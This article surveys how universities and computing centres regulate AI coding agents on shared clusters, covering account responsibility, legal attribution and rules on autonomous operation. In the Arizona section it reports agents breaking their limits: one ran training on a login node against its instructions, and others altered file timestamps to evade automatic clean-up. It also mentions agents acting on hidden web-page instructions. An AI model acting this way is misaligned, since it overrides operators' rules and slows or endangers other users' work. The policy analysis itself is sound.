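# Acceptable-use policies for AI agents at universities and computing centres

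## How AI agents came to run under researchers' accounts

An acceptable-use policy is the set of rules a person accepts to use an institution's computers or services. Universities and computing centres (the organisations that run shared clusters and supercomputers for researchers) wrote their older policies with human users in mind. Researchers now also run AI agents on these machines. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or editing files, in a loop until it finishes a task. The harness is the software that carries out these actions and returns the results to the model. Two common harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

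OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. By July 2026, *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC), described such tools as an essential part of research workflows. Nearly all of this work happens under accounts that centres issued to individual people, and most of the difficulty over rules for agents stems from this.

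### What researchers share on a cluster

A cluster is a large group of computers networked into one system. HCC, the University of Nebraska's computing centre, lists a cluster's main parts as a login node, a management node, worker machines and central storage, with a scheduler tying them together. A researcher connects to the login node over SSH, the standard encrypted way to open a command line on a remote machine. TACC, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, compares login nodes to a prep area in its good-conduct guide of 6 July 2026. People edit files, compile code and submit jobs there, but the real computation should run on the compute nodes. A user asks the scheduler, often a program called Slurm, for a number of compute nodes and a length of time, and the job waits in a queue until the nodes are free.

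A job draws on its project's allocation, the computing time granted to that project, and idle time can count too. On LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, a job that leaves its graphics processor idle uses as much of the allocation as one that runs it at full speed, according to LUMI's *Local agents, remote brains*.

On a shared system, one user's small mistake can affect many others. Dozens or hundreds of people may be on TACC's login nodes at once, and NYU tells its users that a login node that runs out of memory or processing capacity becomes slow and unusable for everyone. TACC also attaches one file system to most of its machines, so a job that overloads the file system slows people on other machines too. A job can do this without handling a huge volume of data. Every time a program opens or closes a file, the request goes through a metadata service that controls access to the file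 system, so a tight loop over many small files can hold up other users.

Deletion is worse because waiting doesn't bring the files back. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) gives each project a short-term work directory that every project member can write to and that isn't backed up. A single command run on the wrong folder there can permanently delete a colleague's results.

Staff cannot watch for all this by hand. BriCS (2026), the Bristol team that runs the UK supercomputer Isambard-AI, counted about 3,800 users on some 850 projects in July, more than 100 users for every member of the team. The team notes in its slides that a centre can't compel users or AI to read the documentation.

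### One step of an agent

Suppose a researcher on a login node asks an agent to find out why last night's job failed. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request like this. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use and a description of the environment, including the current directory. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run `sacct`, the Slurm command that reports how past jobs ended. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Later calls might open the error log, edit the job script and resubmit the job.

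The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that a single typed request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that.

According to CARC's description, dated 16 July 2026, the harness and its commands run on the cluster under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud. The harness sends the model what each step needs (the prompt, the contents of relevant files, edits, command output and error messages) rather than the whole project. Codex also resends the earlier conversation with each request, so the contents of a file the agent has opened leave the site again at every later step until the harness condenses the history. Although the user starts this process, Aalto Scientific Computing, at Finland's Aalto University, points out in *AI Agents on HPC* that the user does not control what goes to the remote model.

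How long the provider keeps the material depends on who pays for the account. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps Claude Code data from commercial accounts for 30 days by default, and enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. For personal accounts the period is 30 days, or five years if the user lets Anthropic train on the data. If two researchers run Claude Code in the same directory, the provider may therefore keep their copies for very different lengths of time. Claude Code also stores a plain-text transcript of each session in the user's home directory and keeps it for 30 days by default.

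### When an agent is on the cluster

Researchers often can't tell whether they are running an agent "on" the cluster, so Aalto's undated guide to its cluster, Triton, describes four common setups. These are the first four rows below. The fifth comes from *Running Agents*, by Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, and the last from LUMI.

| Setup | Harness runs on | Commands run on | Model runs on |
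|---|---|---|---|
| Code editor with an agent extension, no connection to the cluster | Laptop | Laptop | Provider's cloud |
| Command-line agent, no connection to the cluster | Laptop | Laptop | Provider's cloud |
| Code editor on the laptop, connected to the cluster over SSH | Login node | Login node | Provider's cloud |
| Command-line agent started inside an SSH session | Login node | Login node | Provider's cloud |
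| Agent on the laptop that sends commands over SSH | Laptop | Cluster | Provider's cloud |
| Agent on the laptop, model hosted by the user's own job | Laptop | Laptop | Compute node |

People misread the third row because the editor window is on the laptop. Once the editor connects to Triton, its server component runs on the login node, and so does any agent extension. Such a session adds to the load there even when the agent is doing little. *Diamond Agent* (2026), a proposal for running agents across several supercomputers, attributes the load to long-running processes that keep communicating with the model service.

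Centres disagree about the fifth row, in which an agent on the user's own computer works on the cluster remotely. One way to connect the two is an MCP server, which offers an agent defined tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, recommends the remote arrangement for most users. It argues in *Local, Targeting the Cluster* that nothing new runs on the cluster, the user creates no new credentials, and the agent can do exactly what the user could do over SSH. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, advises against much the same arrangement. Its *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* warns that an agent connecting to its Perlmutter machine in this way "appears as you" and bypasses the centre's safeguards. NERSC prefers that the agent run on Perlmutter itself, where those safeguards apply.

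When an agent's harness runs outside the cluster, the cluster receives ordinary SSH commands, which is convenient for the user but leaves the centre with less to control. The commands still use the cluster's resources, and Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* cautions that they run on a shared login node unless the user routes them to a compute node. Researchers already do serious work this way. In the four cases that *ASCEND* (2026) reports, an agent on a personal laptop wrote code, submitted jobs to a remote cluster, diagnosed failures and resubmitted jobs, with no component of the agent installed on the cluster. A human set the goals and approved the resource requests.

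### What the agent inherits

Researchers can install AI agents under their own accounts without an administrator. NERSC's instructions show users how to install Claude Code in their home directories with one command. FASRC, Harvard's research computing group, lets users install the AI tools they need under their own cluster profiles. Aalto has no officially approved way to use agents on its systems, but some of its users have started using them anyway.

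On a Linux cluster, a program normally runs with the identity of the user who started it and passes that identity to any program it starts. When an agent tries to delete a file, the operating system checks only whether the account holder may delete it, regardless of who or what chose the command. NERSC writes in its guidance on coding tools that agents "have the same permissions that you do". They can submit jobs to the same projects and use the same allocation.

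An agent running under a researcher's account usually has far more access than its task needs. Aalto warns that pointing an agent at one project directory does not necessarily keep it out of the home directory, where people store passwords for online services and SSH settings. A sandbox, which enforces technical limits on the files, network and commands an agent can reach, reduces this access. But in the mode NERSC recommends, an agent that can write in only one directory can still read everything its user can.

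Because agents and people share accounts, account records don't show which of them acted. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a measurement of Harvard's cluster in July 2026, had to infer this from the program that started each process.

### The account rules that agents arrived under

Long before AI agents, computing centres tied each account to one person. GÉANT's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a template for European research infrastructures, requires users to protect their passwords and keys and forbids them from intentionally sharing these credentials. It draws on a common baseline text, which the UK research-computing body IRIS (2022) also adopted that May. Users who break the IRIS rules may be liable for the consequences, and IRIS may suspend their accounts and report the matter to their home organisation or the police. Version 12.10 of OLCF's computing policy holds users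 "accountable for their actions" and restricts each account to the person named in the application. If OLCF finds evidence that someone else is using an account, it disables the account immediately.

The fullest version of these account rules is the *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, the US programme through which researchers get time on many national computing systems. Under the policy, dated 9 December 2025, each person may have only one ID, may not share accounts or credentials, and must accept the policy again every 12 months. Principal investigators (PIs), who lead projects and vouch for the people who use their computing time, must vet everyone they add and make sure those people follow the rules. Agents were already in use by then, but the policy's only rule on generative AI covers uploading allocation proposals to unapproved tools.

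One older-style clause in the policy does cover agents, more or less by accident. Users may not let any other person use their accounts, "nor automated processes not initiated by you". On a plain reading, this allows ordinary agent use, because an agent is not another person and the account holder started it. The wording suits a scheduled script, since the user can read every command before starting it. A user who starts an agent has initiated the process but hasn't chosen the commands, and it is unclear from the clause whether that difference matters. "Initiated by you" could also be read to include or exclude cases where the agent starts a second agent or acts on an instruction hidden in a web page.

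Since 2026 many centres have written about agents directly, but their pages are not all equally binding. A binding policy is a condition of access. OLCF's users, for example, must agree to its computing policy before they get an account, and they can lose the account for breaking it. The University of Arizona's undated *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* has the usual parts of a policy: a scope covering all users of the university's clusters, definitions, prohibitions and a section on enforcement.

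Guidance pages advise users on how to stay within such rules. NERSC calls its page on coding agents general guidance and refers users to its acceptable-use policy for what they must not do. Purdue's RCAC calls its page *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* and lists the university policies behind it at the bottom. CHTC, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, labels its text a first draft of recommendations. Ignoring such advice breaks a rule only if the act also breaks the policy behind it, but a centre may still stop the process. Aalto, for example, tells users that its administrators will kill agent processes that threaten the system's stability.

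Some pages fall between policy and advice. FASRC's page on agents is a list of short instructions, several of them advisory, but the centre's index, *Cluster Computing*, lists it under "policy" with the date 8 July 2026.

### "Hope as a strategy"

By then, the people who run clusters were discussing agents with each other. On 19 May 2026, Peter Clapham of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics research centre near Cambridge, asked members of Beowulf, a mailing list for cluster specialists, how they were covering the risks from agents (Clapham 2026, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*).

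Mahmood Sayed replied that his group keeps a backup of all critical and clinical data where no agent can reach it. Agents may "run amok" on the rest, within limits on how many processes they start. Chris Dag said his agent can read logs and submit jobs "as me", but he runs every consequential script by hand and makes the agent check its commands against a library of technical documentation. He estimated that about 90% of the time, this check finds a mistake in settings for the specialist software he supports. He was "kinda terrified" of what less careful users might do.

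The next day Clapham described the community as split between completely segregating access, refusing agents altogether, and "advancing with hope as a strategy". This was one administrator's impression after a handful of replies, but the published rules vary along similar lines. The least restrictive rules, such as FASRC's, make the account holder responsible for whatever the agent does. Without technical controls, this approach comes close to Clapham's "hope". Stricter rules limit what agents may do or where they may run. Arizona forbids agents to act repeatedly without human approval of each action, and TACC confines AI-assisted workloads to compute nodes. CARC builds its rules into the installed software, which blocks some commands before they run. Other institutions control which tools and accounts researchers may use. Harvard, for example, rules out personal AI accounts for work on its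 cluster.

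## The account holder answers for everything the agent does

The rule centres most often publish for agents is that the account holder answers for whatever the agent does. RCAC has the strictest wording, holding users accountable for everything an agent does under their accounts, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". NERSC lists what users answer for, including prompts, commands, software installation and any external network activity "performed by or through the agent".

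Aalto Scientific Computing writes that responsibility "always lies with the person operating the AI agent". LUMI's *AI agent guide*, adapted from Aalto's text, has the same rule, and both centres add that nobody can hold the AI itself accountable. FASRC begins four of its instructions with "You, the FASRC account holder, are responsible". CHTC tells users that saying "The agent did it" doesn't remove their responsibility for deleted data, exposed credentials or an overloaded scheduler.

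FASRC's index dates its page to 8 July 2026, and the other five pages are undated. Most of the material on these pages is guidance based on the centres' account rules. In the table, "general" means a centre's overall statement of responsibility covers the item without naming it.

| Centre | Commands | Data and credentials | Costs and resource use | Installed software | Network activity | Powers the centre reserves on the page |
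|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Named | Data access and modification | Resource use | Named | Named | None |
| LUMI | Named | General | General | General | General | Ending disruptive processes; stricter rules later |
| Aalto | General | General | General | General | General | Killing agent processes; automatic limits on agents |
| FASRC | All actions | Data loss, leaks, breaches of data agreements | Model charges and cluster use | Skills only | General | Automatic limits on agents |
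| RCAC | Everything, as if typed | General | General | General | General | Stopping an agent without notice |
| CHTC | Named | Deletion, exposed credentials | Storage and scheduler load | General | General | None |

The skills in FASRC's row are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. FASRC wants users to review them before use because a skill can change what the agent does. FASRC is also the only one of the six that requires users to monitor charges from the model provider. An agent stuck in a loop can use up a project's computing time while also running up model charges, and FASRC notes that the user may be incurring these costs on behalf of the lab or the university.

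The powers in the last column protect the system and have little to do with blame. When Aalto's administrators kill an agent to save a login node, the user is still responsible for what it did before that and may lose unsaved work. Aalto asks users to say which agents they run, and its staff will go through the logs with anyone who suspects that an agent went wrong.

These pages use "responsible" in two senses. Sometimes it means that the user has a job to do, such as monitoring sessions or reviewing skills, and sometimes that the user takes the consequences whether or not they did that job. Suppose a researcher confines an agent to a sandbox and watches it work, but it still damages a colleague's files. The researcher has done what the centre asked in the first sense, but under RCAC's wording is as responsible as if they had typed the command themselves. None of the six pages sets a penalty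 for harm done by an agent or explains whether precautions would reduce one.

### Why centres choose this rule

A centre can adopt this rule in one sentence, without new software. It covers agents the staff have never heard of, including those that users install in their own home directories. Approving agents individually takes more work. According to CHPC's *Coding Agents*, updated on 6 May 2026, users at the University of Utah may run only agents that the centre has approved, and must also get approval for MCP servers, subagents and skills that can execute code, so staff have to review each of these.

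Holding the user accountable also matches how permissions work. A rule that split blame between user and agent would require distinguishing the user's actions from the agent's, which the operating system doesn't do.

The better argument for holding users responsible is that they can prevent the harm. The user picks the harness and the task, decides where the agent starts and how much it may do without asking, and knows which files matter. The precautions that centres recommend are mostly easy for a user to take. CHTC asks people to start agents in a specific project directory rather than at the top of their home directory. NERSC advises them to copy files out of shared project storage into a fresh working directory before an agent edits them. LUMI recommends a container and suggests that users themselves run Git commands, which record and share versions of code. Staff could hardly do all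 this for thousands of people, and users would have less reason to bother if someone else were held responsible for the mistakes.

Making the account holder answerable is also practical, because account records don't separate a person's commands from an agent's. Anyone could say "the agent did it", and few centres could check. If that excuse worked, careless users would have every reason to use it, even when they had typed the command themselves. This is a good argument for making account holders answerable by default, but it doesn't show that they were at fault in a particular case.

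The argument that users should answer for an agent because they can prevent harm is only as strong as their actual control over it. A person who types a command has at least had the chance to read it, but RCAC warns, just before its "as if you had typed it" rule, that an agent "can issue commands faster than you can read them". RCAC concludes that agents raise the stakes, but it does not change the rule.

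Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, an undated document from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, cover agents that enter university systems in general, rather than clusters. Wharton also assumes that users answer for any action an agent takes on their behalf. Yet it writes that a typical user, "even with training", cannot reasonably work out the right controls across several systems, and that an uninformed user could make a series of reasonable decisions and still expose university data.

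Wharton still holds users accountable, but it adds duties for the institution, which must tell users that a service has agent functions, explain what those functions can do, and provide an approved way to use them. That seems a sensible reading of the rule, but it demands more than a single sentence on a web page.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* challenges the argument from permissions more directly. It argues that centres should treat agents as "first-class principals", parties the system recognises in their own right, with interfaces and policies designed for the way they work. Centres would then no longer treat every command as if the user had typed it. The user might still be responsible, since a centre could give an agent its own identity and also name a person who answers for it.

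### When the rules don't mention agents

Several large computing organisations, including ACCESS, OLCF and NLR (the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL), do not mention agents in their current account policies. NLR last updated its *Appropriate Use Policy* on 5 February 2026. Both NLR and OLCF hold users accountable for their actions.

Clauses at NERSC and RCAC treat an agent's actions as the user's. A centre without such a clause would probably do the same, because the account holder started the agent and nobody else may use the account. However, some of its specific prohibitions fit agents badly because they depend on the user's intention. OLCF forbids unauthorised actions "to intentionally modify or delete information", and bars users from deliberately interfering with other people's access to the system. NLR's ban on destroying data also depends on intention. A researcher whose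 agent deletes a colleague's results hasn't intended to delete them, so staff would have to rely on the general sentence about accountability and argue that it covers the agent.

LUMI applies an existing rule to agents without rewriting it. Its terms of use forbid users to share their credentials or use them to let another party into the system. According to LUMI's guide, a user breaks this rule by giving access to an agent on a machine the user doesn't control, such as an online chatbot that can run tools. Users may run an agent on their own workstation, where they keep their SSH keys. They may also connect that agent to an MCP server on LUMI, but may not let the online chatbot in through the same server. Users are at fault as soon as they make a forbidden connection, even if the agent does nothing harmful with it.

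Restrictive policies also hold users accountable. The rules in the University of Arizona's policy begin with a section on user accountability, then restrict what agents may do.

### The statute Wharton cites

None of the six centres cites a statute on its page, and none really needs one to discipline its own users, because an institution can make responsibility for agents a condition of having an account. But that condition mainly governs the user's relationship with the institution. If an agent leaks a hospital's data, the hospital's claims depend on its own agreements and on the general law.

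Wharton bases its assumption partly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 1999 for US states to enact. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Wharton then quotes a sentence that it attributes to UETA. Under that sentence, no one may deny a contract or other record legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

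The quotation appears to come from a different law, the U.S. Congress's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), known as E-SIGN. It matches section 101(h) of that act word for word. The UETA sections on legal recognition, attribution, errors and automated transactions don't contain it. The mix-up has some legal significance because section 102 of E-SIGN lets a state that enacts UETA displace section 101 in matters of state law.

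The bigger problem is that Wharton treats attribution as the sentence's conclusion, when it is a condition for the sentence to apply. Suppose a lab's agent orders 500 boxes of pipette tips instead of five, and the lab refuses to pay. Section 101(h) stops the lab from escaping the contract merely because software placed the order, but only if some other rule of law already makes the order the lab's. A court might have to decide whether any rule does if the agent had ordered the boxes because of hidden text on a web page. Under section 101(b), this part of the act also leaves people's other legal rights and obligations alone, apart from requirements that contracts and records be written, signed or on paper.

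Most of what an agent does on a cluster falls outside both laws. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a transaction as concerning business, consumer or commercial affairs between two or more persons. UETA's definition is similar, but has governmental affairs in place of consumer ones. An agent that deletes a directory or overloads a login node isn't making a contract, but one that accepts a software licence or buys cloud computing time comes much closer.

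### Better support in UETA, and its limits

Wharton would have found more support in UETA's actual text. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". In their official comments, the drafters at the National Conference count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. They call the agent a "tool" and reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. Massachusetts, Harvard's home state, has enacted section 14 in the same terms.

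For contracts, this is close to the rule that centres want, but the drafters had simpler machines in mind, such as a computer that orders goods when stock information falls within set limits. They assumed that an electronic agent could work only within its "preset programming". They did foresee that artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An agent that chooses its own commands from a one-line request is surely nearer to the autonomous kind. The drafters also wrote that section 9 doesn't change the existing law of attribution.

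Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The drafters wanted this rule to encourage the agent's operator to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen. If the agent makes the error, the outcome depends on any security procedure the parties agreed to use, and otherwise on their contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

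The drafters put an extra burden on the party using the agent because that party could build in the safeguard. On a cluster, control over safeguards is split among more parties. The researcher can turn on approval prompts, the developer of the harness decides how they work, and the centre can limit what any process may do. The same reasoning would give each of them some of the responsibility.

### A closer match in California

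A California law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, fits the centres' position better. It bars a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the governor's signature on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It is close to a statutory version of CHTC's line about "the agent did it". It is also more relevant to a lost dataset, because it deals with harm in general rather than contracts alone.

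The California law, however, applies to developers and those who modify a system as well as to users, so a university that alters a harness before giving it to researchers might be covered too. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A researcher couldn't argue in court that the agent acted on its own, but could argue that nobody would have foreseen what it did. The centres' pages don't provide for a foreseeability argument.

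Baker Botts, a law firm, traces the California law to IBM's 1979 remark that a computer cannot be accountable. Aalto and LUMI also say that agents cannot be accountable, and conclude directly that the user is. Baker Botts concludes that accountability passes to the people who "built, modified, or deployed" the system. The firm's conclusion follows more naturally, because several people might be accountable for what an agent does. Singling out the user requires a further argument, such as the one about who could have prevented the harm.

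### Who bears the loss

When an agent deletes files, the centres generally don't offer to make good the loss. OLCF disclaims liability for data lost for any reason, including negligence. ACCESS users work at their own risk and must back up their own data, and LUMI's file systems have no backups.

If a researcher's agent deletes a colleague's only copy of some results, the centre can disable the researcher's account, but the colleague still has to repeat the experiment. Much of the burden falls on the colleague, who had no say in whether the agent ran. Backups and tighter permissions on shared directories would protect bystanders better than a firmer statement of who is responsible.

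### Principal investigators answer too

At many centres, people other than the account holder also have duties. Argonne National Laboratory, which runs several large US supercomputers near Chicago, recently made this explicit in the terms its users accept.

In January 2026, the *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026) from ALCF, Argonne's supercomputing centre, put duties only on the individual user. Users could not share accounts or login passcode tokens. They had to keep their own computers free of malware and report security breaches, and they agreed to follow all of the centre's published policies.

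ALCF's version of 18 May 2026 keeps all of these duties and adds a paragraph about PIs. A project's PI, or the PI's proxy, must now oversee and manage everyone on the project, make sure they comply with policies and project requirements, and approve and maintain users' accounts, including renewals. ALCF states that nothing in the addendum replaces users' individual obligations, so the PI and the user are both responsible.

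The addendum is binding, and under ALCF's undated *Accounts Policy* the centre disables the account of any user who doesn't follow it. Neither version mentions AI agents, and the May change shouldn't be read as a response to them. The change still matters for agents, because if an agent's actions count as the student's, and the PI must ensure that the student complies, then the PI has some responsibility for how the student uses the agent.

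ALCF hasn't explicitly stated the first step of that chain. Its *AI Guidance*, a separate undated page, allows agents, offers no support for them and recommends running them on compute nodes, but has no clause on responsibility. It does warn that if an agent on a login node repeatedly fails to connect to other Argonne systems, SSH access to that node can be blocked, which could affect many people at once. Only certain staff can lift the block. A PI could hardly be expected to foresee such a block, although the addendum makes the PI responsible for managing the person who started the agent.

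Argonne adopted an old practice. A 2012 NERSC form, which users had to print, sign and send back, already required PIs to ensure that NERSC users fulfilled their responsibilities. NLR requires the same of PIs for everyone working under their supervision. So does ACCESS, which also lets PIs suspend or end a member's access. UCSC's *End User License Agreement (EULA)*, the undated terms for a shared cluster at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has perhaps the broadest wording. It makes faculty sponsors responsible "for the behavior of these users", meaning the people who work under them.

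These duties make some sense for agents. A PI can decide whether a group uses agents, which data they may access and how new students learn to run them, and can ask someone to stop. Watching individual sessions is harder. OLCF holds PIs and users strictly responsible for knowing whether their project generates prohibited data, such as classified information. But it generally won't override the permissions on a member's files to let the PI read them, except in cases such as suspected misuse. Claude Code stores its transcripts in the user's home directory, so a PI who wanted to know what a student's agent had done would usually have to ask the student.

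## Forbidding autonomous operation or limiting where agents run

Some centres also restrict agents in advance, because holding a person responsible for an agent doesn't prevent harm such as the deletion of a colleague's files. The University of Arizona requires a person to approve an agent's actions and forbids agents from working through a task on their own. More often, centres restrict which machines an agent may run on and leave much of the supervision to the user.

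### Arizona's ban on autonomous workflows

The University of Arizona publishes its rules in two undated versions, a full policy and a shorter web page titled *Agentic AI*. The full policy defines an AI program or model as agentic if it can carry out "system actions" for a user, such as running shell commands, changing files, submitting or cancelling jobs, installing software and directing other agents. The definition depends on what the software can do, so Claude Code meets it once a user lets it run commands. A language model that runs on a compute node but only answers questions doesn't meet it, and neither does a coding assistant that only suggests changes.

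Arizona bans "autonomous AI workflows" rather than agentic AI as such. In these workflows, an agent may "repeatedly take actions without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal or threshold the user has set. Almost any use of an agent without a person's approval at each step would fit this description. Arizona's examples include an agent that edits code, runs it, evaluates the result and starts again, one that resubmits jobs based on earlier results, and one that creates subagents.

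The web page sorts ten uses into permitted and prohibited. Arizona permits ordinary machine learning, running language models and chatbots, and coding assistants that work under supervision. It also permits, "with restrictions", agents whose commands the user reviews and approves. The six prohibited uses are:

- agents that submit or operate jobs independently
- unattended control of commands, files or computing resources
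- autonomous workflows that repeat in a loop
- subagents that an agent starts or runs by itself
- computationally heavy agent work on login nodes
- destructive or high-impact operations without supervision

The two versions differ on small actions. The web page forbids agents from executing system commands without explicit approval, which taken literally includes listing the files in a directory. The list of researchers' responsibilities at the end of the full policy calls for approval of "consequential" commands, meaning those that affect jobs, processes, data, permissions or system resources. Under that list, an agent could list files without approval.

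Arizona's reasons include the risk that agents will start too many jobs, use resources unexpectedly or delete data, which any careless user could also do. The reason more specific to agents is that their behaviour may be "probabilistic and difficult to reconstruct after an incident". When a script goes wrong, staff can read it to see what it was supposed to do, but an agent may run different commands each time it is given the same request, and the request may not explain them.

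Arizona's policy also doesn't count safeguards that exist only in prompts or agent instructions as human oversight. For example, a user who tells an agent never to delete anything and to stop after 20 jobs, then leaves it to work overnight, is not overseeing it under the policy.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this clause. It describes an agent that spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network on a shared cluster. The agent's written instructions forbade it to train models on the login node, but it tried to do so twice early in the project. Safdar and Saadeldin fixed the problem with a small script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job.

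*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* reports similar behaviour on Harvard's cluster, where agents ran computations on login nodes and changed file timestamps to protect the files from automatic clean-up. Some of those agents may never have been told not to do this, so Safdar and Saadeldin's case is clearer evidence, although it concerns only one agent.

Other centres rely more on written instructions to the assistant. NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, an undated guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, recommends an instruction file in the project directory as the most reliable way to make an assistant follow the guide's advice. NCAR also tells users not to let assistants run commands without asking.

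Arizona's enforcement section lets staff stop jobs, processes and sessions when they observe activity "consistent with an autonomous or improperly supervised AI agent", even if they can't yet tell what the user intended. They contact the user afterwards when practical. Repeated or significant violations can lead to temporary or permanent limits on access.

### One parameter search, run three ways

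Suppose a researcher wants to find the best learning rate, batch size and two other settings for a small neural network, and has enough computing time for 100 training runs. Each run is one job. The researcher could organise the search in three ways:

- **A script:** An optimisation algorithm looks at the results so far and picks the next four numbers, and the script submits the job. Nobody approves anything after the script starts.
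- **An unsupervised agent:** The agent reads the results, decides what to try next and submits the job itself, until it has used up the 100 runs.
- **A supervised agent:** The agent does the same work, but the researcher approves each command before it runs.

Arizona permits the script as ordinary machine learning, prohibits the unsupervised agent, and permits the supervised agent with restrictions. But the script also submits jobs based on previous results, which Arizona gives as an example of a forbidden workflow when an agent does it.

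Forbidding autonomous operation is a poor way to prevent overload, because a hundred jobs put much the same load on the scheduler whoever submits them, and a script with a faulty loop could submit thousands overnight.

The line makes more sense as a protection against unexpected actions. The script can vary only four numbers, and a colleague could read all of it in a few minutes. If a run fails because the disk is full, the script records a failure and moves on, or crashes, whereas an agent might delete old files to make room. Approval prompts give the researcher a chance to see the deletion command before it runs, though NERSC warns that people who must approve too many routine actions stop treating the prompts as a safety signal.

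Arizona's rule is too strict for an agent that can do very little. The researcher could give the agent no shell and only one tool, which accepts four numbers within fixed ranges and submits one job per call, for up to 100 calls. This agent could do hardly more damage than the script, but Arizona would still forbid it because nobody approves each step. The clause on prompts seems to allow technical limits as a form of oversight, since it rejects only safeguards "contained only in prompts or agent instructions", but the definition of an autonomous workflow makes no exception for them.

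A researcher running a search like this one probably loses little under the ban. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of tuning a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor. The team repeated each experiment three times and scored the methods by the tuned model's prediction error.

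When every method searched the same 14 settings, the best classical algorithm reached 0.9768 and the best method using only a language model reached 0.9862. Two of the language-model methods ran out of memory about as often as random guessing did, even though they had a record of which earlier runs had failed.

An agent that could rewrite the training code did better, reaching 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, about the same as the best classical algorithm. Ferreira and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a researcher with a fixed list of settings already has a good method that Arizona allows.

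The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. A classical algorithm proposes the settings, and on 30% of the runs a language model can replace them with its own. Arizona applies its agent rules to a language model once it can "execute commands or independently take actions". Centaur's language model chooses experiments without anyone's approval, but it can only supply numbers, and ordinary software does the rest, so Arizona would probably permit it, which seems right.

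### Rules about where agents may run

A centre can restrict where agents run without having to define autonomy, though these restrictions vary widely.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, has the tightest rule on data. Its undated guidelines prohibit any AI tool on the cluster that sends prompts, data or metadata to outside servers, including through usage analytics or automatic update checks. This rules out the usual setup for Claude Code or Codex, in which the model runs in the provider's cloud. It also rules out AI extensions in a code editor connected to the cluster over SSH, because the extensions run on the cluster. Researchers may use models that run entirely on the cluster with no outside connection, or internal AI services that have passed a security review.

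Fred Hutch also wants AI tools to write workflow files, which describe the steps of an analysis, rather than submit or manage jobs themselves. A person then reviews the file before it runs on shared resources, and the lab has a reproducible workflow to publish. In the search example, the agent would similarly write a script, and the script would run the search.

*Using AI agents with Isambard*, a guide from BriCS, the team behind the UK supercomputer, tells users to run agents on their own computers, not on Isambard. The guide is undated but includes sample output from August 2026. The agent recommends commands, and the user checks them against the documentation, copies them into a terminal and runs them. Users may not give the agent a persistent connection to Isambard or let it execute commands they haven't reviewed. To make the agent's advice more accurate, BriCS supplies a plugin with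 nine sets of instructions on topics such as the scheduler and containers.

Under this arrangement, RCAC's rule that users are responsible for an agent's commands as if they had typed them is almost literally true. The arrangement is also slow, because an agent that needs three log files and a job's status to diagnose a failure has to ask the user for each of them.

TACC and Clemson University let agents onto their clusters, but only on compute nodes. In its guide of 6 July 2026, TACC tells users to obtain a compute node before connecting the AI tool to it, and it charges the computing time to the project's allocation. Users who break the rule can face reduced access or "administrative action". The sample session in *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto*, Clemson's undated page about its cluster, reserves four processor cores for two hours before starting Codex. Clemson also forbids using assistants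 to send Slurm commands in rapid loops or to change shared software.

Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Cleveland considers AI agents "no longer appropriate" on login nodes because they often use computing resources there and may make the nodes slow or unstable. The rule is one sentence on an undated, general page about good practice. The words "no longer" suggest that CWRU once tolerated agents on these nodes.

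Aalto Scientific Computing has instead set up a separate login server for people who connect with coding tools, including ordinary code editors. An agent that overloads this server should do less harm to users of the main one. Aalto still advises against long unsupervised sessions on the separate server.

NERSC is less strict and usually lets users start an agent on an ordinary login node, where it may run small programs for tasks such as debugging. Long or demanding work must run elsewhere. NCAR has a similar rule and provides a command that submits a single heavy step, such as compiling a large program, as a job on another node and waits for it to finish. An agent can easily follow the rule by putting this command in front of any heavy step.

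LUMI restricts agents according to who controls the machine they run on. Its ban on sharing credentials rules out agents on third-party systems, such as Claude's web version and Replit (an online programming service), but not agents on the user's own workstation.

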